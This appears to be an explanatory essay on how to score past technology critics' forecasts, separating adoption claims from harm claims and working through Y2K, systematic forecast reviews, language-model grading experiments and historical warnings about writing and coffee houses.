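# Were past technology critics right? Scoring their forecasts of adoption and of harm separately

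## What are adoption claims and harm claims, and how is each graded?

Some critics of new technologies predict that people will not want them or will soon tire of them. Others predict damage to children, jobs or public life. When people judge new warnings, such as those about artificial intelligence, they often look at how earlier critics did and treat both kinds of forecast as a single record. It makes more sense to score them separately, because a critic who was wrong about sales may still have been right about the damage.

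Suppose a newspaper columnist wrote this in 1960 about the wall screen, an appliance that never existed:

> Fewer than one household in ten will ever buy a wall screen, but children in those homes will read half as much as they do now. If wall screens became common, the public libraries would close and the nation would grow vulgar.

The opening words are an adoption claim, a forecast about whether, how fast or how widely people will use a technology. Forecasts that a technology will fail also count. The part about children is a harm claim, a forecast that a technology will cause a specific kind of damage to people or institutions. The part about libraries is a conditional harm claim, which holds only if many people use the technology. The word "vulgar" is harder to classify.

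A capability claim forecasts what a technology will be able to do, whether or not anybody uses it. The columnist would have made one by adding that wall screens would never show color. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, quotes a real capability claim from 1975, that a certain satellite system would relay data at gigabit rates by 2000. An engineer could check that without knowing how many customers the system had.

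Adoption claims and harm claims draw on different knowledge. A critic needs to understand prices, rival products and what people will put up with to forecast adoption, but needs to understand how a technology affects its users to forecast harm. A columnist who knows little about the appliance trade may still know a great deal about how children spend their evenings. Underestimating adoption can even make a correct harm claim matter more, since a screen that takes time from reading does more damage in 70% of homes than in 7%.

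### Pool's four types of forecast

The closest existing scheme comes from Ithiel de Sola Pool, an MIT political scientist who sorted 186 old predictions about the telephone into four types in a 1983 study. Book and Frontani later applied the same types to press predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995 in *Forecasting the Internet*. The examples in the table are invented.

| Pool's type | Form of the forecast | Wall-screen example | Place in the adoption/harm split |
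| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | People will use the technology in manner x | Families will watch plays at home | Adoption claim |
| B | People will use it in manner x, and society will change in manner y | Families will watch plays at home, and actors will lose their living | One adoption claim and one harm claim |
| C | With wide use, society will change in manner x | If every home has one, libraries will close | Conditional harm claim |
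| D | Other propositions | It will never show color | Often a capability claim |

Pool's types don't match adoption and harm claims exactly. They don't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so a forecast that wide use will make a country more democratic and a forecast that it will make the country more vulgar are both type C, though only the second could be a harm claim. Type A also covers ways of using a technology, and a technology can spread widely without a predicted use catching on. For example, Nicholas Negroponte of MIT predicted in 1995 that internet users would have software agents assemble a personalized electronic newspaper, a prediction Book and Frontani classified as type A. Testing it would require counting the readers of such newspapers, not all internet users.

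Type B needs the most care because it combines two claims that are easy to grade as one. In 1992 the network engineer Vinton Cerf forecast 100 million American internet users by the end of the decade, with tens of millions more abroad, and added that such reach was bound to change how people think about their world. Only the forecast of user numbers has a figure and a deadline, and its accuracy would not support the claim about how people think.

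Sorting forecasts is much easier than grading them. Book and Frontani's student coders agreed with one another 89 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the stage of the work. But Book and Frontani did not try to mark the predictions right or wrong, because they judged that most were worded in ways nobody could measure.

### The grading rules

A grader starts from the original article, speech or book, which must be dated. The date shows what the author could already see, and a "forecast" of something under way deserves little credit. The grader needs the original wording because retellings tend to leave out qualifications, and so excludes lines that survive only in later collections of foolish predictions.

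The grader then takes every testable claim in the chosen text, including the dull ones. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, with writers listing a few prescient forecasts or a few badly wrong ones depending on whether they think it feasible. Grading every claim prevents this kind of selection within a text, but someone could still choose a text because its forecasts were badly wrong. Selection effects (distortions that arise when the forecasts people collect differ from the forecasts people made) therefore remain a worry.

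Adoption claims are graded against usage figures, such as the share of households that own a device or the hours people spend with it. This is often mechanical, but the figures have to match the claim. Muehlhauser discusses a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. Researchers found two sources to check it against, but the two disagreed substantially, and one counted people from age 15. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000 raised the question of what counts as a city. The terms "user" and "household with access" are similarly ambiguous.

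Grading a harm claim means asking whether the outcome occurred, whether the technology helped cause it, and whether it was as large as the critic claimed. Data showing that people read less would answer only the first question, because reading might decline for reasons unrelated to wall screens. Answering the second requires a comparison, for instance between towns that got the technology early and towns that got it late. The technology need only have helped cause the outcome, since few social changes have a single cause and a critic who named a real contributor deserves credit. Because of the third question, a critic who forecast ruin doesn't get full marks if the harm was small.

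The answers lead to one of four verdicts. A harm claim that passes all three questions gets "occurred". If the technology contributed to the predicted damage but the damage was clearly smaller than the critic claimed, the verdict is "occurred in weaker form". The verdict is "did not occur" if the damage never came, or if it came but good evidence shows that the technology did not contribute to it. "Unresolved" is for testable claims on which the evidence is missing or contradictory. Adoption claims get the same four verdicts but skip the question about causes, so they will probably be unresolved less often.

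Richard Albright used an earlier verdict scale when he asked eight experts to independently judge 100 technology forecasts for the year 2000. Its five grades were "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". According to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a forecast counted as accurate if the experts' grades averaged 2 or lower, meaning "Okay" or better. "Bingo" was a grade for being remarkable as well as right, whereas the four verdicts above leave out how remarkable a forecast was.

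The weaker grade exists because near misses are common. Hines, who coordinates the University of Houston's graduate program in foresight, reviewed the same 100 forecasts and judged that 49 percent had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25 percent came close. The hit rate, or share of gradable claims that came true, would therefore be about half if near misses were excluded and about three quarters if they were counted. Any hit rate should show the weaker cases separately.

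### Claims that resist a grade

Some claims are too vague to grade. Muehlhauser gives a forecast from 1964 that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That might be right if wide access means thousands of people, but it is wrong if it means billions. One engineer told *Wired*, the technology magazine, that violent conflicts between virtual and actual communities would be a permanent feature of the cultural landscape by 2015. The deadline is exact, but it is unclear what would count as such a conflict. Under Muehlhauser's sensible test, a claim is graded only if every reasonable reading of it gives the same result. Otherwise it gets no verdict and stays out of the hit rate. "Unresolved" is a separate label for claims that are clear but lack enough evidence to grade.

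Vague deadlines are a smaller problem. Book and Frontani found that most internet forecasts used phrases like "in the years ahead". For these forecasts, the grader has to choose and state a date for judging the evidence, because "did not occur" may only mean "has not occurred yet".

A conditional harm claim can be graded only if the technology spreads. If the wall screen flops, nobody can learn whether a country full of wall screens would close its libraries, so the claim gets no grade. The claim becomes gradable if the screen sells, but then the columnist's adoption claim has failed. So a critic who predicts both that a product will fail and that its wide use would do damage can't be proved right on both counts.

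Value judgements such as "vulgar" or "shallow" get no verdict either, because two people could agree on every fact about what a nation watches and still disagree about whether it is vulgar. If the critic ties the word to something measurable, such as a prediction that theaters will stop staging Shakespeare, the grader can grade that prediction. The grader shouldn't choose a measure for the critic, because that choice would largely decide the result.

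A prediction that a new medium will displace an old one is an adoption claim about the old medium, though it resembles a harm claim. Usage figures show whether the old medium shrank. As with harm claims, the next question is whether the new medium caused the decline or the audience was leaving anyway. "Replace" and "reduce" should be graded differently. If a critic said that screens would wipe out books, and book sales fell by a fifth because of screens, the prediction came true in a weaker form. The loss of an old medium counts as harm only if the critic named people or an institution it would hurt.

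### Averted harm and the year-2000 bug

A predicted harm may also fail to occur because people acted on the warning. This is an averted harm, and it would be unfair to mark the critic down for it. Vanston, chairman of the consultancy Technology Futures, even claims that the best forecasts often never come true, because decision makers act to prevent them. But defenders of any failed alarm can claim that the harm was averted. The year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is a good test of how much evidence this claim needs, since people still disagree about it.

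The Y2K bug arose because programmers from the 1960s onward saved storage by writing years with two digits, so a program could take "00" for 1900. Calculations that compared dates across the turn of the century could then go wrong. For example, a bank card that expired in 2000 might appear to have expired in 1900. By the late 1990s, forecasters were predicting widespread computer failures and severe economic damage on January 1, 2000, and a fringe predicted the collapse of industrial society. These were pure harm claims because computers were already widely used, so their adoption was not in question.

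Governments and companies responded with a large repair program. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) put American spending at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates run to $300 billion or more. When the date arrived, the committee counted hundreds of reported problems, most of them quickly fixed and none seriously disruptive. Severe damage did not occur, but people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented it.

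The best evidence that they were comes from tests that engineers ran before the date. Thomas (2017) collects several in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor computers forward to January 1, 2000, and the reactor shut down. Chrysler tried the same at an assembly plant in 1997, and the security system let nobody in or out. Britain's defense ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. Some faults were not fixed in time. A system that nine British hospitals used to screen for Down's syndrome miscalculated mothers' ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results. Nobody noticed until a health visitor saw an unusual number of affected births.

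These cases show that the fault was real and could do harm, but they are much weaker evidence of how common serious faults were. In one of Thomas's own examples, the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date functions in about 83. Of those, 4 percent, or about three controllers, had a year-2000 problem, which still mattered because Kraft considered every controller critical. The Senate committee's figures for embedded chips, the small processors inside elevators, pumps and other machines, also suggest that faults were rare. Projections from late 1998 and early 1999 were that 2 to 3 percent of the chips would fail. Analysis of tests from the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 percent, at least two thousand times lower.

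The economist John Quiggin, who had argued in print in 1999 that the Y2K threat was overblown, looked for places that had skipped the repairs. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) points to Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and to Eastern Europe, which ignored the problem almost entirely. Some small firms and schools in rich countries were also unprepared. Few in any of these groups had significant trouble. Quiggin also notes that many organizations began their 2000 fiscal year during 1999, when the consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of failures to occur, and that nobody reported a critical system failure that year.

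Defenders of the repair program reply that the laggards had some protection. The Conversation says software makers sent patches worldwide, so organizations that did nothing themselves still benefited. The Senate committee adds that late starters could use American tools and experience, and that more repair went on in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realized. Quiggin answers that such free-riding is inconsistent with the official account, in which people had to check huge numbers of individual devices. He adds that if it worked so well for Italy, Australia should have tried it too.

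Both sides have a point here, I'd say at least as far as the evidence goes.

Patches can explain why an Italian office running standard software had few problems in January 2000, but not why custom programs that nobody had touched also ran with little trouble. Italy did some repair work too, so the comparison with the United States is between less repair and more repair. Thomas reproduces figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center that put 1999 spending at about $97 per telephone line in Italy and $195 in the United States. The full gap was wider, because American organizations had also spent heavily in earlier years.

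A lack of reported failures is also weak evidence that no harm occurred. The Senate committee observed that companies and countries had no incentive to report failures, and that 32 countries told the international center they had no incidents while reliable news services were describing some. The hospital screening error shows that a serious fault can go unnoticed. But a breakdown on the scale that forecasters had warned of could hardly have stayed hidden.

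Everyone in the dispute also had a position to defend. Thomas had led the Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, the senators had pressed for the spending, and Quiggin was on record as a sceptic. A neutral evaluation might have helped, but Quiggin found that no government had carried out a serious one. Twenty-five years after the date, Quiggin reported in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind. Quiggin does accept that systems which depended on exact dates and could not be allowed to stop needed repair in advance, so the disagreement is only about the rest, which Quiggin would have left alone until it broke.

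So the Y2K forecasts need more than one verdict. Industrial society did not collapse, but the repairs had little to do with that, since the chips that were supposed to cause the collapse hardly ever failed in tests. The shutdown of particular systems, like the Swedish reactor's computers, was an averted harm, because engineers saw the failure in a test and had time to deal with it. The claim that the economy would have suffered severe damage without the repair program is unresolved.

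The same standard can be applied to other warnings. To call a harm averted, a grader needs evidence apart from the warning itself that the danger was real, and evidence that people's actions affected it. A comparison with places that did not act is very helpful, if one exists. An averted harm keeps the verdict "did not occur" but is labeled as averted, and the grader counts it as neither a hit nor a false alarm. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that later evidence shows was not real. If the evidence for the label is in dispute, the verdict is "unresolved". Without such a standard, forecasters could say that a harm was averted without having to show it. As Quiggin points out, people who recommended full repair ran little risk, because they could always credit a quiet New Year to the repairs.

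### Why probability scores rarely apply

Forecasting researchers have a better tool than verdicts when forecasters state probabilities. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the U.S. Weather Bureau. For events that either happen or don't, the usual form of the Brier score is

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Take two people who each make ten forecasts, five of which come true. One gave every event a 50 percent chance and scores 0.25. The other gave every event 90 percent and scores 0.41. Their hit rates are identical, but the second was badly overconfident, and the score picks that up.

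Old critics almost never stated a probability p. Muehlhauser found that even formal long-range forecasting exercises often left out degrees of confidence, or used words like "possibly" and "likely", which people interpret very differently. Treating every flat assertion as a probability of 100 percent would add no information, because each hit would add 0 and each miss 1, making the Brier score simply the share of misses, which the verdicts already give. Other researchers have proposed inferring probabilities from a forecaster's wording, but Muehlhauser wants to see this method tested further before relying on it.

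Verdicts also don't account for how hard a forecast was, and no scoring formula fixes this by itself. Anyone can build a good record by predicting the obvious. In his studies of expert political judgment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock addressed this problem by giving every question a fixed set of answers, so he knew in advance how often random guessing would succeed. No such rate is known for a forecast like "the public libraries would close". If critics were right more often about one kind of claim than the other, part of the reason could be that those claims were easier to predict.

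### The columnist's verdicts

To grade the 1960 sentence, suppose that the following figures, all invented, are available for 1980.

The columnist's adoption claim was that fewer than ten percent of households would ever own a wall screen. Seventy percent do, so the predicted outcome did not occur. Because the columnist said "ever", later sales can't change this verdict.

In 1960 children read for 40 minutes a day. By 1980 those in homes with a screen read for 30 minutes and those in homes without one read for 36. Reading fell in both groups, so the screen can account for at most the 6-minute difference. Perhaps the families that bought screens were less bookish to begin with. But suppose that in towns where screens went on sale five years late, the same gap opened five years late. That makes it likely that the screens helped cause the drop. Six minutes is 15 percent of 40, and the columnist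 had predicted half, so the predicted harm occurred in weaker form.

The claim about libraries applied only if the fashion spread, which it did. Three percent of libraries closed between 1960 and 1980, the same share as in the previous twenty years, so the predicted harm did not occur. If sales had stopped at 5% of households, the columnist would have been right about adoption, and the library claim would have received no grade.

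"Vulgar" is not graded, because the columnist attached nothing measurable to it. Of the remaining claims, the one adoption claim failed, one harm claim came true in a weaker form, and the other harm claim failed.

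## What have systematic reviews of old technology forecasts found?

Several researchers have graded large sets of old forecasts, but none separated claims about adoption from claims about harm. The closest is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compares predictions Americans made in those years with what happened later. Wise's sample contained 1,556 published predictions of social, technological, economic and political change, according to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980).

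### Predicting a technology and predicting its effects

Fewer than half of the predictions in Wise's sample had come true or were coming true. Counting the ones still in progress was generous, since even the most recent predictions were about 35 years old when Wise published.

Wise also compared predictions of technological changes with predictions of their effects, and found the predictions of effects significantly less accurate. Wise's abstract gives no hit rate for either kind, so the size of the difference is unclear. It may be small, because if the 1,556 predictions were split evenly between the two kinds, a gap of about five percentage points would pass the usual test of statistical significance.

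O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a section of a forecasting textbook, reports hit rates for 18 areas of technology. In the median area, 45 percent of forecasts were right. The rate was lowest for housing, at 18 percent (4 of 22), and highest for new materials, at 78 percent (14 of 18). With so few forecasts in each area, changing one or two doubtful verdicts could move either rate by five or ten points. The textbook calls the overall result much better than chance, but nobody knows the chance rate.

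Wise's two kinds of prediction, of technological changes and of their effects, don't correspond to adoption and harm. Effects include benefits as well as harms. If someone in 1910 had predicted that electric appliances would shorten the housewife's day, or that they would put maids out of work, either would have been a prediction of an effect. A technological change can happen even if hardly anyone uses the technology. Engineers have built several flying cars, so a forecast that they would do so was right about capability, but a forecast that families would own them was wrong about adoption.

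Predictions of effects can also be expected to score lower because a technology that never arrives can't have the predicted effects. Suppose half of the predicted technologies came about, and forecasters were right about the effects of four in five of those. Then only 40 percent of the predicted effects occurred, against 50 percent of the predicted technologies, even though the forecasters understood effects fairly well. If Wise marked predicted effects wrong when the technology never spread, instead of leaving them ungraded, part of the gap comes from the technologies that never arrived.

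Wise also found that predictions of no change did neither significantly better nor significantly worse than predictions of change, so doubting a novelty was not generally the safer forecast. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject. Armstrong, describing the same study, reports that people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do slightly better than outsiders. On either reading, expertise gave little advantage, which counts against the idea that a critic who knows a lot about children, for example, should be good at forecasting how a new medium will affect them.

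### Two collections of predictions about the telephone and the internet

Book and Frontani compared Pool's 186 telephone predictions, which span 65 years, with 244 internet predictions they had collected, which span only three. They sorted both sets into Pool's four types and found no significant differences in the share of each type, though a somewhat larger share of the internet predictions concerned ways of using the technology and a somewhat smaller share concerned changes in society as a whole.

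The two collections differ more in subject. Book and Frontani report that most of the telephone predictions involved economics, while the internet predictions were more often about exchanging ideas and information. The difference may reflect where they looked. They searched a news database for "Internet" and related terms together with words such as "predict" and "forecast", drew heavily on *The New York Times* and *Wired*, and added Negroponte's book *Being Digital*. Most of the predictions they found came from people with a stake in the internet. This kind of search can easily miss a critic who writes that computers will ruin conversation but never uses a word like "predict".

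Book and Frontani declined to grade the 244 predictions, so nobody can cite them as evidence that early commentators were good or bad forecasters. They do note that forecasters in 1993 correctly foresaw the importance of online bank records and airline tickets, but they picked out these successes afterwards and did not count the misses.

Their reason for declining applies to every other study too. If most published predictions are too vague to measure, any hit rate describes only the measurable minority. That minority probably contains more adoption claims than harm claims, because a forecast of user numbers specifies what to measure and a forecast of social decay usually doesn't. A careful grader must discard vague claims, and may therefore discard much of what the critics cared about most.

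### Forecasts of what engineers would achieve

Most of the forecast collections that reviewers have graded are about inventions. The best known comes from the 1967 book *The Year 2000*, in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they called "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reported in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. Muehlhauser (2016) put the share at about 45 percent in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, and Hines counted 49 percent of the same list as clear hits.

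Accuracy varied widely between fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than about half. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a Bell Labs summary of the study, lists the other fields, which include defense, health, aerospace and "lifestyle". Among the best-rated forecasts were pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation lasting months or years and nuclear explosives for mining. Albright's explanation is that in 1967 anyone could see computing and communication getting steadily better and cheaper, so a forecaster only had to extend the trend.

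Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. They may not have meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would happen, but Muehlhauser finds support for that reading in a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described those as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", or probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. This suggests that they gave each of the hundred "very likely" innovations more than an 83 percent chance. If they gave each one 90 percent and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45. Answering "50 percent" to every item would have scored 0.25, which is better.

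Muehlhauser cautions that the judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had occurred, partly because of items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit". He also notes that nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items, so there is no way to tell which ones seemed obvious at the time. Kahn and Wiener said their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, although their list of "very likely" innovations is hard to read as anything but predictions.

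*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher success rate, with a mean grade of 0.76 on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about ground warfare technology around 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, among them a magazine article, a think-tank report and a war novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements, with at least four grading each one. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually took the prevailing grade and gave extra weight to whoever knew the field best.

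Two other figures are more generous. By the scientists' grades, 81 percent of the statements were at least half true, and Kott and Perconti judged that 89 percent pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still attracting investment. The 89 percent is hard to accept as a measure of accuracy, because a line of research can attract money for thirty years without producing what the forecaster described.

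Forecasts about information technologies were more accurate here too. The 38 statements about sensing, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but their data did not explain why. The pattern therefore holds in three collections. Television, the internet and social media are all information technologies, whose capabilities seem to have been easier to forecast than those of most technologies.

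Two of Kott and Perconti's choices limit what their score of 0.76 means. First, they counted a technology as available if any advanced country had a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in experimental use. They rejected adoption as a measure because armies often wait to field a weapon until they need it, so the score applies only to claims about capability. Second, they removed the forecasters' hedges, so that "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available by 2020". This made the statements easier to grade but held the forecasters to stronger claims than they had made.

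A more serious gap, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count the new technologies that their sources had failed to predict. A hit rate doesn't measure these omissions. If a forecaster makes ten predictions and eight come true, the hit rate is 80 percent, even if forty important new technologies appeared in that period and the forecaster missed thirty-two of them. The problem is worse for warnings, where the omission is a missed hazard, a real harm that nobody warned of or whose warning people ignored. Critics might have an excellent record on the dangers they named and still have overlooked the worst one.

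### Why the hit rates differ so much

The results of these studies differ partly because they defined success differently. Fye et al. were strict about dates. According to Kott and Perconti, the study counted a forecast as a success only if the event occurred within 30 percent of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 that a device would arrive in 2010 would succeed if the device arrived between 2007 and 2013.

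| Study | What the forecasts were about | What counted as success | Share successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wise | Technological changes and their effects | The prediction had come true or was coming true | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Judges' average grade was "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by about 2020 | The technology was ready for use somewhere, with partial credit | 76% |
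| Fye et al. | Technology events with a stated year | The event came close to the stated year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |

Fye et al. also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Ignoring dates when scoring forecasts will therefore favor experts. For critics' forecasts, though, the date often matters less than whether the event happens. A warning that a medium will harm children is still useful if the harm takes twenty years to appear instead of ten.

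*Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes a 2012 report that, unlike most of these studies, has a baseline. In the report, written for the consultancy Tauri Group, Carie Mullins assessed 2,092 technology forecasts and compared eight forecasting methods with random guessing. Six methods did better than guessing. For the other two, qualitative trend analysis and gaming and scenarios, the evidence of any advantage was too weak to rule out luck. In a later report, Mullins notes that forecasts more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones. Newspaper critics' forecasts are usually qualitative and long-term, so these findings are discouraging, although Mullins sampled professional forecasts rather than newspaper columns.

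Partial credit can change a result as much as dates can. The Center for Inquiry (1997), an American organization that investigates paranormal claims, published a comparison of experts with psychics. The experts scored 16 percent and the psychics 6 percent when only clear hits counted. With partial hits included, the scores rose to 35 and 14 percent, and only then was the experts' lead statistically significant.

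The widest disagreement between graders concerns the inventor Ray Kurzweil. By a count his admirers often repeat, 115 of his 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", or 86 percent in total. Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, graded the Wikipedia list of predictions that one of those admirers had cited and got 7 percent. Readers can't choose between the two figures from the percentages alone, but Luu at least explains the grading in enough detail for them to check it.

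Luu took Kurzweil and others from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing people by their results. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, had mostly written too vaguely to score. Since everyone on the list had done badly, Luu then added people from memory who seemed to have done well. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, scored 50 percent. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent, mostly by taking the other side of other people's bad predictions and making very conservative predictions of his own.

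Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory and acknowledges that this may have biased the comparison. That selection also weakens Luu's main lesson, that accurate forecasters know their subject deeply. In a far larger sample that was not selected for success, Wise found almost no benefit from expertise. Caplan's perfect score came largely from doubting other people's wilder forecasts, but predictions of no change had no advantage in Wise's sample.

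### Grading by language models

In 2022, researchers at Arb spent about eight person-weeks collecting and hand-scoring predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, found the results mixed and wrote on the blog Cold Takes that there was no clear benchmark for "fine" or "bad" accuracy.

Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, tested whether two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and o1, could find and score predictions as Arb had. Spicer gave them a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The models found 10 of the 14 and gave 7 of those the same score as Arb's graders. Spicer had adjusted the instructions several times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, which makes the agreement less impressive. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

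Two of the four predictions the models missed were about birth rates and policies to lower them. Spicer had told the models to extract only predictions related to technology, and suspects they excluded these two as unrelated. Anyone grading harm claims this way would need different instructions, because a prediction about families or politics may not mention technology.

In December 2025, a much larger exercise by Karpathy (2025), *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, had GPT-5.1 read discussions from December 2015 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and grade how well the commenters had foreseen the next ten years. Karpathy (2025), in *HN Time Capsule*, reports that covering 930 threads cost about $60, so reviewers can afford to grade large samples instead of a few threads chosen by hand.

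But the grades mix forecasting with good judgement. Karpathy's *Hall of Fame*, a ranking of the most prescient commenters, includes a comment that earned an A+ for being "clear-eyed" about the programming languages Go and Rust. That is praise for an analysis, and it is hard to say what event would have proved the comment wrong. Another A+ went to a comment about Go's need for a feature called generics, which is closer to a testable forecast. The model did not grade forecasts of adoption and harm separately, though someone could ask it to do so using the same threads.

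### What the studies imply for adoption and harm

Only one of these projects, TechCast, had forecasters predict adoption itself. In this long-running project, described by Kott and Perconti, forecasters name the year in which a technology will reach 30 percent adoption in industrialized countries. The average error for forecasts ten years ahead was reportedly plus three or minus one years. That is quite good, but TechCast's record on when people will adopt a technology is poor evidence about the many critics who deny that people ever will.

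There is no comparable figure for forecasts of harm. The closest is a study, which Kott and Perconti also summarize, of 18 predictions from 1981 about mental health care. Nine were about things that would happen within thirty years and nine about things that would not, and 13 of the 18 proved right. Coin tosses would do that well only about one time in twenty. So forecasts about institutions can succeed over a long period, although 18 predictions are very few and they were not specifically about harm.

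These samples are also a poor basis for judging critics, because most of the forecasters were futurists, engineers, military analysts and investors in the technology, and many of them hoped it would succeed. An essay on the personal website jakecuth (2026) argues that confident predictors get the headlines and funding, while experts who say they don't know when something will work get neither. Critics are selected differently, since editors have more reason to print an alarming warning than a mild one. There is little reason to think that the two selection effects distort hit rates equally.

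That leaves Wise's comparison as the only broad evidence, and it suggests that harm claims should do worse than claims about the technology itself. If critics of television or the internet turn out to have done better on harm than on adoption, the choice of technologies may be part of the reason. People still read television's early critics because television succeeded, and a technology's success makes every forecast of its failure wrong but doesn't make forecasts of harm wrong. A fair test of adoption claims would also have to include critics who correctly predicted that a product would fail, most of whom people have had no reason to remember.

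## How do old warnings about writing, coffee houses, machines and the telephone hold up?

Writers often cite the best-known critics together, usually to show that alarm about new technology is foolish. Socrates attacked writing, Charles II tried to shut the coffee houses, textile workers feared machines, and Western Union turned down the telephone. According to the blogger algon33, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee.

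The 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right*, by algon33, argues that critics in the familiar stories about writing, coffee houses and textile machines named real effects but expected more ruin than came. algon33 writes that books made educated people worse at reciting epic poems, coffee houses bred revolution, and machines put textile workers out of work. The essay doesn't quote the critics or give evidence for these effects, so both the warnings and the effects need checking.

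### Socrates on writing

In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, probably written in the early 300s BCE, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the invention of letters and promises that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus answers that writing will make people forgetful, because they will stop practicing their memory. In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, he calls writing "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". He adds that pupils will read many things without instruction, and so will seem to know a lot while remaining mostly ignorant.

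Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories, then agrees with Thamus. Socrates also complains that a written text can't answer questions, choose its readers or defend itself. But he allows that a wise man may write down reminders for his own old age and for others who follow the same path. Retellings tend to lose these details. Wondermark's *True Stuff*, a web article on past alarm about inventions, presents the argument as a warning that people would no longer need ideas of their own, which Socrates doesn't say in the passage.

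In Plato's story, Thamus doesn't predict whether people will adopt writing. His warning that writing would cause forgetfulness is a forecast only within the story, since Greeks had been writing for centuries by Plato's time and Plato could see the results. As algon33 says, probably fewer educated people can recite an epic now than in antiquity, but that would only show that people stopped practicing one skill. Thamus predicted a broader forgetfulness, and nobody measured Greek memories, so the verdict is "unresolved". His claim that readers would only seem wise is too vague to grade.

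### Charles II and the coffee houses

In *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses*, dated December 29, 1675, Charles II ordered coffee houses in England and Wales to stop selling coffee, chocolate, sherbet and tea from January 10. He complained that tradesmen wasted time there that they would probably have spent working, and that "Idle and disaffected persons" used the houses to invent and spread false reports, which defamed his government and disturbed the peace.

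Charles claimed that coffee houses were harmful, but he was hardly forecasting, since he wrote that they "have produced very evil and dangerous effects". He made no claim about adoption beyond complaining that there was a "Multitude" of them. He also did not write that coffee houses would destroy society, an exaggeration that algon33 attributes to their critics.

The ban collapsed within days. Cowan's *The Rise of the Coffeehouse Reconsidered* (2004) describes how the keepers petitioned the king on January 6, pleading that they had already paid for stock, leases and servants. The king's legal advisers could not agree on whether he could cancel licenses granted under a statute. The *London Gazette* then printed two proclamations. Charles II's *A Proclamation for the better Discovery of Seditious Libellers* offered £50 for exposing the author of a libel, and the other let coffee houses trade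 until June 24. Keepers had to pledge £500 to do their utmost to keep out scandalous papers and to report within two days any that got in. Charles later extended the reprieve and never enforced the ban, so it can't have averted the harms he complained of.

Political talk in the coffee houses continued, and at least once it harmed the government. In October 1676, Cowan reports, officials dropped a naval expedition against the pirates of Algiers because news of it had reached the coffee houses, where they presumed the pirates had spies. The harm in that case came from a true report rather than a false one. The claim that coffee houses spread talk harmful to the government is scored "occurred", but Charles earns little credit for foresight, because customers had been spreading such talk for years before 1675.

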